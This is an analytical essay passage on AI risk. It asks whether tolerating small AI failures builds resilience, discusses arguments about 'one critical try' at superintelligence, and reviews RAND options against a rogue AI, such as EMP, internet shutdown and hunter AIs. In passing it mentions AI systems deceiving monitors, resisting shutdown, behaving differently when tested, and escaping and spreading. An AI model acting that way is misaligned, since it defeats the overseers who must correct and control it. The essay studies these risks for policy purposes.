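Wion and colleagues then simulated severe fires of the same extent at many random places in the landscape. In every simulation, the fires destroyed some of the old scarred trees, so the researchers concluded that fires this severe could not have happened there in the previous five centuries. The forest is also failing to grow back, because the middle of a large burned patch is too far from living conifers for their seeds to reach it, and shrubs that resprout from their roots take over. Wion and colleagues call this a regime shift and attribute it to a warming climate as well as the loss of mild fires, so the study doesn't show how much of the damage fire suppression alone caused.

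Suppression does not have this effect everywhere. *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) found that fires in California's shrublands had not become larger since 1910, and that large ones did not depend on old, built-up fuel. Keeley and colleagues suggested that suppression was instead offsetting the extra fires that a growing population started. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) found that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent in simulations of Catalonia. Wion and colleagues themselves note that severe fire is normal in some forests, such as those of lodgepole pine, which is adapted to recover from it.

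Researchers disagree even about dry forests. In *Countering Omitted Evidence of Variable Historical Forests and Fire Regime*, Baker, Hanson and colleagues (2023) argue that these forests historically had both mild and severe fires. Using nineteenth-century land surveys, old photographs and charcoal, they estimate that frequent mild fires occurred in only about 14 per cent of dry forests in the western United States. Falk, Peterson and colleagues had reported important errors in the land-survey method in *Unsupported inferences of high severity fire*. Baker and colleagues reply that critics have ignored the studies that validated it. The two camps have argued since the 1990s, and three of the critics also worked on the Jemez study. But even Baker and colleagues accept that mild fires dominated much of the driest Southwest, mostly in New Mexico and Arizona.

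The ecological claim therefore holds best where frequent mild disturbances remove what feeds severe ones. Even there, the evidence has gaps. The review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025) notes that few researchers have monitored the long-term effects of fire suppression. A planner applying this argument to AI would have to identify what feeds large failures and show that small failures remove it.

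### Past populations and repeated crises

People can learn from a crisis, so small failures might help a society even if they remove no fuel. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues compared how populations in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, coped with repeated downturns over 30,000 years. They inferred population changes from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites. If a region has many dated remains from one century and few from the next, its population probably fell. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's dates and counted a downturn wherever the number of dates fell significantly below it. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

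They scored each downturn in two ways. Let *b* be the level of activity at the start, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end. Then

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*|/(|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|),

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*|/(|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and ends at 90, resistance is about 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Resilience would be 1 with a full recovery and 0 with none. The median resilience was 0.64. The resilience score measures how much of the loss a population had made up by the end of a downturn, which is close to engineering resilience. Neither score measures the largest shock a population could have survived.

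Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than several other groups, so Riris and colleagues think the spread of farming may have made people more vulnerable and given them more practice at recovering. They speculate that people learned about their land from downturns, which also strengthened their knowledge-sharing networks and encouraged them to build infrastructure.

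These figures show a correlation among groups that left records, and populations that survived their crises left more records. For example, ten droughts might strike ten villages. Five villages die out in the first drought, while the other five were sturdy from the start and survive all ten. Archaeologists would find 55 cases of a village facing a drought, 50 of them from the sturdy villages. Villages with many droughts would seem better at surviving them, although no village had learned anything. Riris and colleagues controlled for differences between regions, but groups within a region can also differ, as these villages do. They also left out regions where earlier studies had reported no downturns, so they could not compare frequent downturns with none.

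The researchers' measure of frequency may also produce part of the correlation. They numbered each region's downturns in order and divided each number by that downturn's length. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 400. Shorter downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may also be shallower simply because they had less time to deepen. The scores don't account for the size of the shock, so a population that suffered many mild droughts would appear more resistant than one that suffered a single terrible drought.

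Other cases are mixed. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied eight centuries of building activity in the southwestern United States, during which Pueblo societies went through five major transformations. Resilience declined before all but one of them, so living through earlier upheavals had not made these societies steadily more resilient. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, found that forests that had been disturbed more often in the past recovered faster. But they warned that this result conflicts with studies of recent human disturbance, which differs greatly from natural disturbance.

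The archaeological study makes it plausible that societies can benefit from surviving repeated shocks, but it is weak evidence for letting shocks happen. AI also changes on a much shorter timescale. People who suffer a downturn every few generations have time to pass on what they learned, whereas AI systems may change several times before an institution acts on one failure.

### Who bears the small failures

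Social scientists who complain that resilience theory hides relations of power argue that it describes adaptation as something a system does by itself, when in a society particular people choose how to adapt and may be in conflict over it. *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience* (2023) discusses Neocleous's harsher criticism that resilience is by definition "against resistance". People under an oppressive government may need to change their situation, and praising them for enduring it helps the government.

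A dictatorship that survives every protest is resilient, and a polluted lake can be resilient too. *The need for general adaptive capacity* (2024) acknowledges that its analysis does not settle whether resilience is good, and cites a description of resilience as "a highly political concept".

Resilience researchers have replied that they do study conflict and power. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) describes Hahn and Nykvist's review of 183 papers on resilience in societies and their environments. About a third of the papers treated adaptation as something people do intentionally, often by building networks to change who holds power. Hahn and Nykvist conclude that it is wrong to say the whole field ignores intentions. *Expanding the contribution of the social sciences to social-ecological resilience research* (Stone-Jovicich, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) introduced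 a special feature on the subject in one of the field's journals.

The reply answers the broadest version of the criticism, but a third is still a minority. Hahn and Nykvist also searched 798 papers and found that only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, though this count misses papers that discuss it only in the main text. Their most useful proposal is that researchers either avoid the word "desirable" or say by what standard, or for whom, an outcome is desirable.

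Anyone who calls a failure "small" should say for whom it is small. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a disability payment to 2,000 people in a country of 50 million. The failure is tiny for the country but may be ruinous for the people who lose the money. If officials let it run for a month to learn how the system goes wrong, those 2,000 people bear the harm, while what officials learn mostly benefits others. A government can make such a policy fairer by asking people for their consent beforehand and compensating those it harms. It still has to decide whose losses it will accept, and it can't get that answer from ecology.

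### The climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, takes the case against preventing failures much further, arguing that, on certain assumptions, safety measures make an AI disaster worse. It presents the argument as a puzzle. The reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks highly implausible, so readers have to decide which assumption to reject.

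They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher, but she will still fall, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may now kill her. It would therefore be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen.
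2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we introduce safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.
5. So we should not introduce the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a day of chaos in a hospital would not count. The argument is that AI's power keeps growing while safety measures postpone a failure, like fuel building up in a forest. This does not count against all safety measures, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

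Some arithmetic shows how the argument works. Suppose that the first failure would kill 10,000 people if it came this year, and that the toll rises by 20 per cent for each year it is delayed. If the chance of failure in any year is *h*, the expected number of deaths in the first failure is

10,000 × *h*/(1 − 1.2 × (1 − *h*)),

as long as *h* is above one sixth. With *h* at 50 per cent, this comes to 12,500. If safety measures cut *h* to 20 per cent, it rises to 50,000, because the failure tends to come later. At one sixth or below, the expected toll has no upper limit, at least on paper, where the population never runs out.

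### Three replies to the argument

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists reject the first premise, that failure is certain. They have to show that safety will improve faster than danger grows, because making disasters rarer only delays the first one. If *h* starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the failure never happens, and the expected toll falls to about 4,200.

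Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, for three reasons:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches, so its reliability has a ceiling.
- **Perfection barrier:** each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, just as the middle of a bullseye is harder to hit than the rest of the target. Causing damage takes no such precision.
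- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** even if powerful AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will vary. A brief period in which danger is ahead could be enough for a disaster.

The bottleneck is the strongest of these, because if *h* can never fall below some minimum above zero, failure is certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. If *h* stays at a minimum of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a failure within a century is under 10 per cent. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the failure would be, and many people would say it is too high for an existential catastrophe.

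Holists object that the argument considers too little of the overall outcome. Some think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a highly speculative gamble. Others give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, where only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be as sure of what AI will do later as the example assumes we are of the terrorist's plans. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could make the disaster happen sooner.

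The village example points to a more serious weakness than they allow. The calculation above counts only the first failure. Suppose instead that developers carry on unchanged after each failure, so that failures can recur every year and the toll of each new one keeps rising by 20 per cent a year. Expected deaths over ten years are then about 130,000 if *h* is 50 per cent and about 52,000 if it is 20 per cent, so in this case safety measures save lives. An early failure is better than a late one only if it stops or slows the growth of AI's power, so the argument depends on society reacting well to its first AI disaster.

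Other holists think a more serious first failure would be useful, which is almost the opposite of the case for tolerating small ones. They argue that a climber who breaks her ankle will change her approach, while a climber who falls from four feet may learn little. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. That assumes one fall has no effect on the next climb, which these holists deny. The paper's other reply, that institutions may apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI, is better. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the possibility that a serious first failure would end all climbing for good, which they call "somewhat naive", but they admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

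Mitigation means reducing the harm of a failure once it happens, so this reply is the closest to the case for recoverability. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they doubt that it would do much against the worst failures, because damage can be much harder to undo than to cause, as cancelling the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing the stone, and deaths can't be undone at all. Mitigation can also affect when failures happen. If it delays them, AI will be more powerful when they come. Making their timing less predictable can also be harmful, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage, while a failure that is equally likely to come in year one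 or year nine does 41 on average.

They allow one important exception. Handles fixed to the cliff make the climber less likely to fall, and she can grab one to slow her fall if she does. She may climb higher and still come to less harm. Defences that both prevent failures and limit their damage could have the same effect. For example, a power company that divides its network into separate sections makes it harder for an AI agent to take over the whole network and easier to restore the parts the agent does reach.

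### Stopping the climb

Many of the people most worried about AI have a simpler answer, which is to stop building more powerful systems rather than try to make them safe. Such a halt is also a safety measure, but premise 3 doesn't apply to it, because AI does not become more powerful while the halt lasts. In the arithmetic above, the toll would then stay at 10,000 however late the failure came. Other safety measures could also delay the failure without making it worse.

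Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to develop such systems, but leave this possibility for later work. They also say that their argument might justify banning some AI research or restricting hardware, so someone who accepts it could end up supporting very strong prevention.

A halt escapes the argument only if it stops the power of AI from growing. If one country stops and others continue, that power keeps growing, and the difficulties of nonproliferation return. After a temporary halt, development may resume at lower risk if researchers have used the time to reduce *h* enough. Otherwise, it resumes with AI at the same level of power and with the same risk.

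### When a small failure teaches anything

Small failures can help a society prepare for a large one only under certain conditions.

**The failure has to be survivable.** This condition applies to the policy of tolerating small failures as well as to each failure. Suppose a government tolerates ten small failures a year and learns enough from them to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If each small failure has a 1 in 500 chance of growing into that catastrophe, the ten together add about two points, so the policy does more harm than good even if the small failures do no damage themselves. Isolation can reduce the added risk. If an AI agent fails on a network with no outside connection, the chance that the failure spreads may be low enough for the lesson to be worth having.

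**People have to see it.** An unnoticed failure still does harm, but nobody learns from it, as with the Anthropic incident that went undiscovered for seven months. Success led the agencies Holling and Meffe describe to stop monitoring once things seemed to be under control. An AI developer that has gone a year without a known incident may be tempted to do the same.

A small failure helps protect a society against a large one only if the two have similar causes. In the Jemez Mountains, mild fires reduced the risk of severe ones because both burned the same fuel. In California's shrublands, large fires did not depend on old fuel, so burning it off would probably not have prevented them. When a faulty update halts a hospital's scheduling, staff learn to work from paper, which would help in any outage. They learn little about an AI system that resists being switched off, and lessons from weak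 systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

**Someone has to act on the failure, and in the right way.** OpenAI's staff traced the June alert correctly but let the test continue. People can also draw the wrong lesson. Kreider and colleagues point out that when crews put out all the mild fires, the public sees only the terrible ones and becomes less willing to let any fire burn. Like the German foresters with their nesting boxes, a developer may patch the flaw an agent used but leave in place the training that taught it to look for flaws. The response also has to be fast. If a regulator needs two years to change its rules and developers release a new model every six months, the rules will address a model four generations old.

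A society can often meet these conditions without waiting for a real failure. Forest managers light controlled fires in suitable weather because the fuel itself has to burn. A hospital needs only the practice, which it can get from a trial shutdown on a quiet day with extra staff on duty. Developers can stage an attack by an AI agent on an isolated copy of their own network. Such drills give much of the hoped-for benefit of small failures, and the organisers can stop them at any point. A real failure can still reveal a danger that nobody thought to rehearse, but nobody can promise beforehand that such a failure will stay small.

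## Which AI failures would be irreversible?

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and are still free to act. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided global risks into endurable ones, which humanity can recover from or find ways to cope with, and terminal ones, which destroy it or cripple it for good. Societies learned to handle wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error because these recurred and left survivors. With a terminal risk, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it before it has ever happened.

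One of Bostrom's examples is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but if it had, nobody could have used the result to plan a safer test.

Bostrom's claim is true almost by definition if it means that nobody learns from the terminal event itself. Most of the later dispute is about how much people can learn from smaller errors beforehand, which the claim leaves open.

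When a survey asked experts how societies could become resilient to AI, the AI safety researcher Krueger (2026) objected that the question took humanity's survival for granted. Krueger thinks human extinction from AI could be more likely than not, and wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." Krueger mainly proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

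Krueger is right that society can't recover from human extinction. But extinction isn't certain, and a hospital's backup generator is worth having as long as hospitals exist. Some recovery measures also make extinction less likely, such as a reliable way to cut off a rogue AI system before it spreads. Krueger's argument is therefore a good reason to put preventing extinction first when the two compete for money or attention, but not a reason to abandon recovery.

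### When the repair breaks the repair channel

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against relying on recovery. Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at superintelligence, and uses three historical failures to explain why that is dangerous.

The first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had expected it to need fixes eventually, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact. Because no one could reach the lander in person,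 they had no way to repair it without the radio link.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, a later probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced slow leaking over an eleven-month flight in zero gravity.

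The third failure is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In the timing condition, *D* + *A* < *T*, they were counting on a *T* of several days. In 1940 the German army came through the forest too fast for them, and France fell.

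### Many tries within one attempt

People may be able to repeat the parts of a project without being able to repeat the whole. France had many chances to fight German soldiers and could learn from each battle, but Yudkowsky argues that all those battles belonged to one war. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

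A failure that unfolds gradually is also not much easier to recover from if its steps come too quickly to rebuild defenses between them. For example, German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications before the second arrived.

AI developers can test a model, correct it and test it again thousands of times. But people can only survive a test if the AI in it is unable to kill everyone, and an AI that reasons well will know that it is unable to. The developers' methods then have to work on an AI that is able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a thief who thinks ahead will pay back the ten dollars to get the billion.

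Yudkowsky argues that good engineers succeed at projects with no second chance mainly by refusing the ones they don't understand well enough. In his view, nobody with their judgment would try to build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so he is not simply asking AI companies to be more careful.

Yudkowsky's three examples show that some projects allow only one attempt and that skilled people can fail at them. They are weaker evidence of how often such attempts fail, because he chose three that did. A commenter on the essay points out that Germany also had only one attempt in 1940 and succeeded. How hard the problem is and how much the real attempt differs from the tests matter at least as much as the number of attempts.

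Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, describes how cubesats became more reliable with repeated attempts. Cubesats are very small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20 per cent, which the engineer credits to experienced companies that launched many copies of the same design and to parts that had already flown on other people's satellites. People got better at building cubesats because losing one did not stop anyone from launching another.

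### How much can people learn beforehand?

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Yudkowsky published in 2022. Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but expected people to learn a lot about it from experiments before then. Marks added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the problem and work on it.

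In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Marks set out this view more fully. At each level of AI capability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Work with weaker systems can substantially lower that chance, depending on three things:

- how long people have with the weaker systems
- how well they use the time
- how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones

This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AI systems that can manage it from then on.

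The essay answers that people can learn from earlier attempts and still not learn enough. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would probably have failed sooner without those lessons, but NASA still lost it. Several commenters noted that the remaining disagreement is about how much experiments help. Both sides accept that experiments help and may not help enough, but neither has measured how well lessons from weak AI apply to AI that could take over.

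In an earlier exchange with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with invented numbers. Suppose that 24 things change between an AI that cannot take over and one that can. Developers notice early signs of 12 of them, and anticipate and deliberately study 6 more. They don't foresee the last 6, which cause a third of their solutions to fail. Yudkowsky assumed that this would be fatal. Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change, and thought the step would be much less dangerous if developers could be confident that the AI wasn't working against them.

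Whether it is fatal for a third of the solutions to fail also depends on whether all of them are needed. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent two-in-three chance of working. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96 per cent. Redundant safeguards can therefore help a great deal if they fail independently, but AI safeguards may not. If several monitors read the same reasoning from a model, that reasoning could mislead all of them, as it would have misled Anthropic's new monitor in the Mythos 5 incident.

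Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also replied to the essay, thinks there will be several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If each of two tries has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between developers raise the risk further. His personal judgment is that developers have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of losing control if they continue with their present plans.

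Kokotajlo also says that a capable AI, unlike a rocket or a car, may be able to tell when it is being tested, and can behave differently when the stakes are real. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, by contrast, the Claude models mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones.

According to Kokotajlo, people can make a future critical try less dangerous in two ways. Highly realistic tests would make it less of a first try, while monitoring and layers of redundancy would make a failure less likely to end in catastrophe. The second way is to make failures recoverable, so even this pessimistic account gives recovery work a role in preventing the worst outcome.

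One commenter placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, because it could reveal a problem while there is still time to act. Another replied that the company would continue anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up, and face the same danger later. OpenAI, for example, continued after the June alert.

### What exactly is irreversible?

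The phrase "one try" can also mislead because it has two possible meanings. It could mean that the first misaligned general AI system will kill everyone. That looks false, since today's systems are already fairly general, Anthropic has judged some of its own to be misaligned, and those systems did limited harm. It could also mean that nobody will be able to withdraw AI once it is in wide use. That may well be true, but it is also true of electricity and the internet, and it does not imply that anyone dies.

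This criticism works against careless versions of the argument, but Yudkowsky makes neither claim. He uses "single attempt" to mean the whole effort to survive AI that can kill everyone, however many weaker systems come first. The criticism does show, though, that a society could adopt AI irreversibly without irreversibly losing control of it.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, asked whether any extinction threat gives people more than one shot. If "one shot" means only that extinction is permanent, the phrase adds nothing new. A commenter gave the most useful answer, defining a critical try as one where the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. Deflecting an asteroid usually isn't a critical try, because if a mission misses, people can send another as long as there is time. Launching a superintelligence is one, because if it goes wrong, the superintelligence can stop anyone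 from launching a better one. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between war and policing. France fell when the Maginot Line failed, but a city whose police fail to stop a crime can try again.

When people call a failure irreversible, they may therefore mean any of three things:

- **An event is irreversible** if nothing can undo it. Deaths are the plainest case, and extinction is the extreme one.
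- **A lever is irreversible** if one way of undoing the damage has stopped working, though others may remain. Cutting the inflow cannot clear some lakes, but dredging might. Nobody could repair Viking 1 by radio, but a technician standing next to it might have managed.
- **A time limit makes a failure irreversible** if a remedy works up to some moment and not afterwards.

The only option with an irreversible event is to prevent it. If a lever might stop working, people can prepare a backup. If there is a time limit, they can try to act sooner or extend it.

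### Five conditions for recovery

Whether a society can recover from an AI failure depends mainly on five conditions:

1. Enough capable people survive.
2. They can stop the cause.
3. The means of repair lie outside what failed.
4. There is time to act.
5. Nothing intelligent is working to keep the new state in place.

Viking 1 failed the third condition because the radio link was among the things that broke. France failed the fourth in 1940, and then the fifth, because the occupiers worked hard to stay. France still recovered when Allied armies freed it in 1944. They could do this because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not part of the failure.

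So the fifth condition is not strictly necessary. An intelligent opponent makes recovery harder mainly by attacking the other four conditions. It can kill or imprison capable people, protect the cause, seize the means of repair and use up the time. A society can still win if it has a strong enough ally outside the opponent's reach, but no such ally exists if the failure covers the whole world.

| Failure | Capable people survive? | Can they stop the cause? | Is repair outside the failure? | Is there time? | Is there no intelligent opponent? |
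|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of AI-dependent infrastructure | Yes | Usually | If someone has prepared it | Usually | None, unless it is an attack |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Very probably | They can slow it | If stockpiles exist | Depends on the pathogen | None, unless attackers strike again |
| Release of a dangerous open-weight model | Yes, at first | Not by recall | Yes, in other defences | Perhaps months | Some users may be hostile |
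| Seizure of power using AI | Yes | While enough people can refuse | If some institutions or states stay free | Until the rulers are secure | No, the rulers resist |
| Takeover by AI | Uncertain | Perhaps, early on | Doubtful | Possibly very little | No, the AI resists |

### Outages, pandemics and open models

Suppose a faulty update to the AI system that balances a country's electricity supply shuts down the grid, and engineers soon know the cause and can remove it. The third condition is the most likely to cause trouble, because the corrected software may have to arrive over a network that needs electricity, and the AI tool that diagnoses faults may run in a data centre that has none. The repair would then depend on the system that failed, as it did on Mars.

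Engineers could restore power without the failed AI if they had paper manuals, independent radios and generators, and had practised a restart without AI. With this preparation, a recovery strategy would suit an outage well, although some people who depended on the power may die. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience a core element of national AI strategy as AI agents become part of economic, technical and social systems. The more of those systems rely on the same agents, the fewer tools people will have that still work when the agents fail.

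In an AI-assisted pandemic, people can switch off the AI that helped to design the pathogen, but the pathogen keeps spreading. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what could protect people before vaccines exist. It considered three kinds of pathogen:

- A **fast** one spreads rapidly from person to person.
- A **silent** one spreads widely before anyone has symptoms.
- A **saturating** one grows in the environment itself and threatens animals and plants as well as people.

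Against the first two, RAND recommends larger stocks of respirators and air cleaners, and a network that can detect a pathogen no one is specifically looking for. The network matters most for the silent kind, because *D* would otherwise include the whole period before people fall ill. RAND also wants to protect the workers who keep hospitals, transport, water and energy running, so that the disease does not cause further failures. Protecting them helps meet the first condition, because survivors can rebuild only if enough of them can do the necessary jobs.

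Surviving a saturating pathogen might require sealed zones where people could live for a long time, and RAND says these zones still need research and development. A society that faced such a pathogen before the zones existed could fail both the third and fourth conditions.

Extinction would take much more than a deadly virus. The Sociable quotes another RAND study, from 2025, which found that AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy the pathogens, and that these steps would only start a pandemic. The RAND scientist Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy. If that is right, humanity could recover from most AI-assisted pandemics, which would make them endurable in Bostrom's sense. Preventing them would still be worth almost any reasonable effort, because they could kill millions of people and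 no recovery would undo those deaths.

Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is irreversible in a narrower sense. Developers can't recall the model, but defenders may still be able to block its dangerous uses. This has already happened in biology. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most capable in detail. They rated 13 as a high priority for reducing risk and found that many of the riskiest were fully open source. Governments therefore have to rely on other measures, such as DNA screening.

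Whether society can recover from a model's release depends on the worst harm the model could cause or enable before defences are ready. Society can recover from a wave of fraud, even though the model stays available for ever. But if the model could help someone create a saturating pathogen, or could take over by itself, the decision to release it may be the last chance to prevent the catastrophe.

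### A seizure of power

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian lock-in among the main sources of catastrophic risk from AI, alongside loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. Lock-in is a state of society that sustains itself and defeats attempts to change it.

Suppose a head of government uses AI agents to take over the ministries, the courts and the army. Most people survive and probably know within hours what has happened. Whether they can reverse it depends on who can still refuse to cooperate.

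Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable risk for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover, though it could be terminal for the people it persecuted. By that standard, a seizure of power is an existential catastrophe only if it becomes permanent and worldwide, or nearly so. In an interview in *Mankind is underestimating risk* (2012), Bostrom said that past tyrannies all eventually fell, but that new technology could keep one stable permanently by making it much easier to watch a population and weed out dissidents.

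Powerful AI could strengthen a tyranny in at least two further ways. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can desert or disobey. If machines did their work and obeyed only the ruler, a mutiny or a general strike would be much less of a threat. Rulers also die, and their successors often quarrel or change course, but a ruler might leave AI systems with orders to enforce the same rules indefinitely.

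Lock-in is still not certain. The AI systems might malfunction or disobey, members of the regime might turn on one another, and free countries might put pressure on it from outside, as the Allies did on the occupiers of France. But the fall of past tyrannies is weak evidence that this one would fall, because they all depended on human helpers.

A seizure of power can therefore be reversed only for a limited time. If the ruler needs a year to replace a human army with machines, soldiers can end the regime during that year by refusing orders, but refusing afterwards would achieve little. People would probably notice the seizure quickly, so *D* could be short, but they would also have to act together before the replacement was complete. A rule that no single person may command a country's military AI would make a seizure less likely and leave someone able to resist if one happened.

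### Does an AI takeover have a recovery phase?

The most relevant study of this question is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025). It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or is likely to, that it threatens catastrophe soon, and that it can keep running without people to maintain its machines. Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and examines three options.

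**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded in space can produce a pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion delivers a pulse near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need about 150 to cover 15 million square kilometres, a tenth of the Earth's land. Buildings would weaken the pulse, by a factor of ten if they were windowless with metal siding. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse could also wreck the power grids and communications people needed to fight the AI, while the AI carried on with shielded robots or restored itself from backups.

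**Shutting down the internet.** The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, relies on root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. The US government might be able to shut these down. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. To stop networks from routing traffic, the government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably abroad. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

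Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and unless they had prepared another way to communicate, they would have lost one of their main ways to coordinate that work.

People might use other AI to fight a rogue AI. One proposal is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the rogue AI and deletes it. People could give the hunter whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. But the hunter would have to be independent enough to win and also stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible.

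Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing this situation is paramount.

Vermeer's study strongly supports Krueger and Yudkowsky about the late stage of a takeover, but it does not rule out a recovery phase. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or splitting up networks, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also assumes that governments have made no arrangements with each other beforehand. A recovery phase is therefore most likely early, while the AI still depends on a limited number of machines that people can find and switch off.

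Defenders would first have to know what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Hugging Face's defenders faced the same question in July 2026. In a takeover, any time spent answering it would add to *D*.

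How long the early phase lasts depends heavily on how capable the AI is. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a rogue AI of roughly human ability decides not to build a more powerful successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. The AI escapes and spreads, and people face a long contest with a network of its copies. In that scenario, people might have months to cut off its computing power, whereas a superintelligence might leave them no time.

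*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence. Defenses that could stop a superintelligence trying to do harm would also make society much safer from a hostile state or company that controlled one, and from dangerous open models. But defenders could not rehearse against a real superintelligence, so they too would face Yudkowsky's problem of having to succeed on the first critical try.

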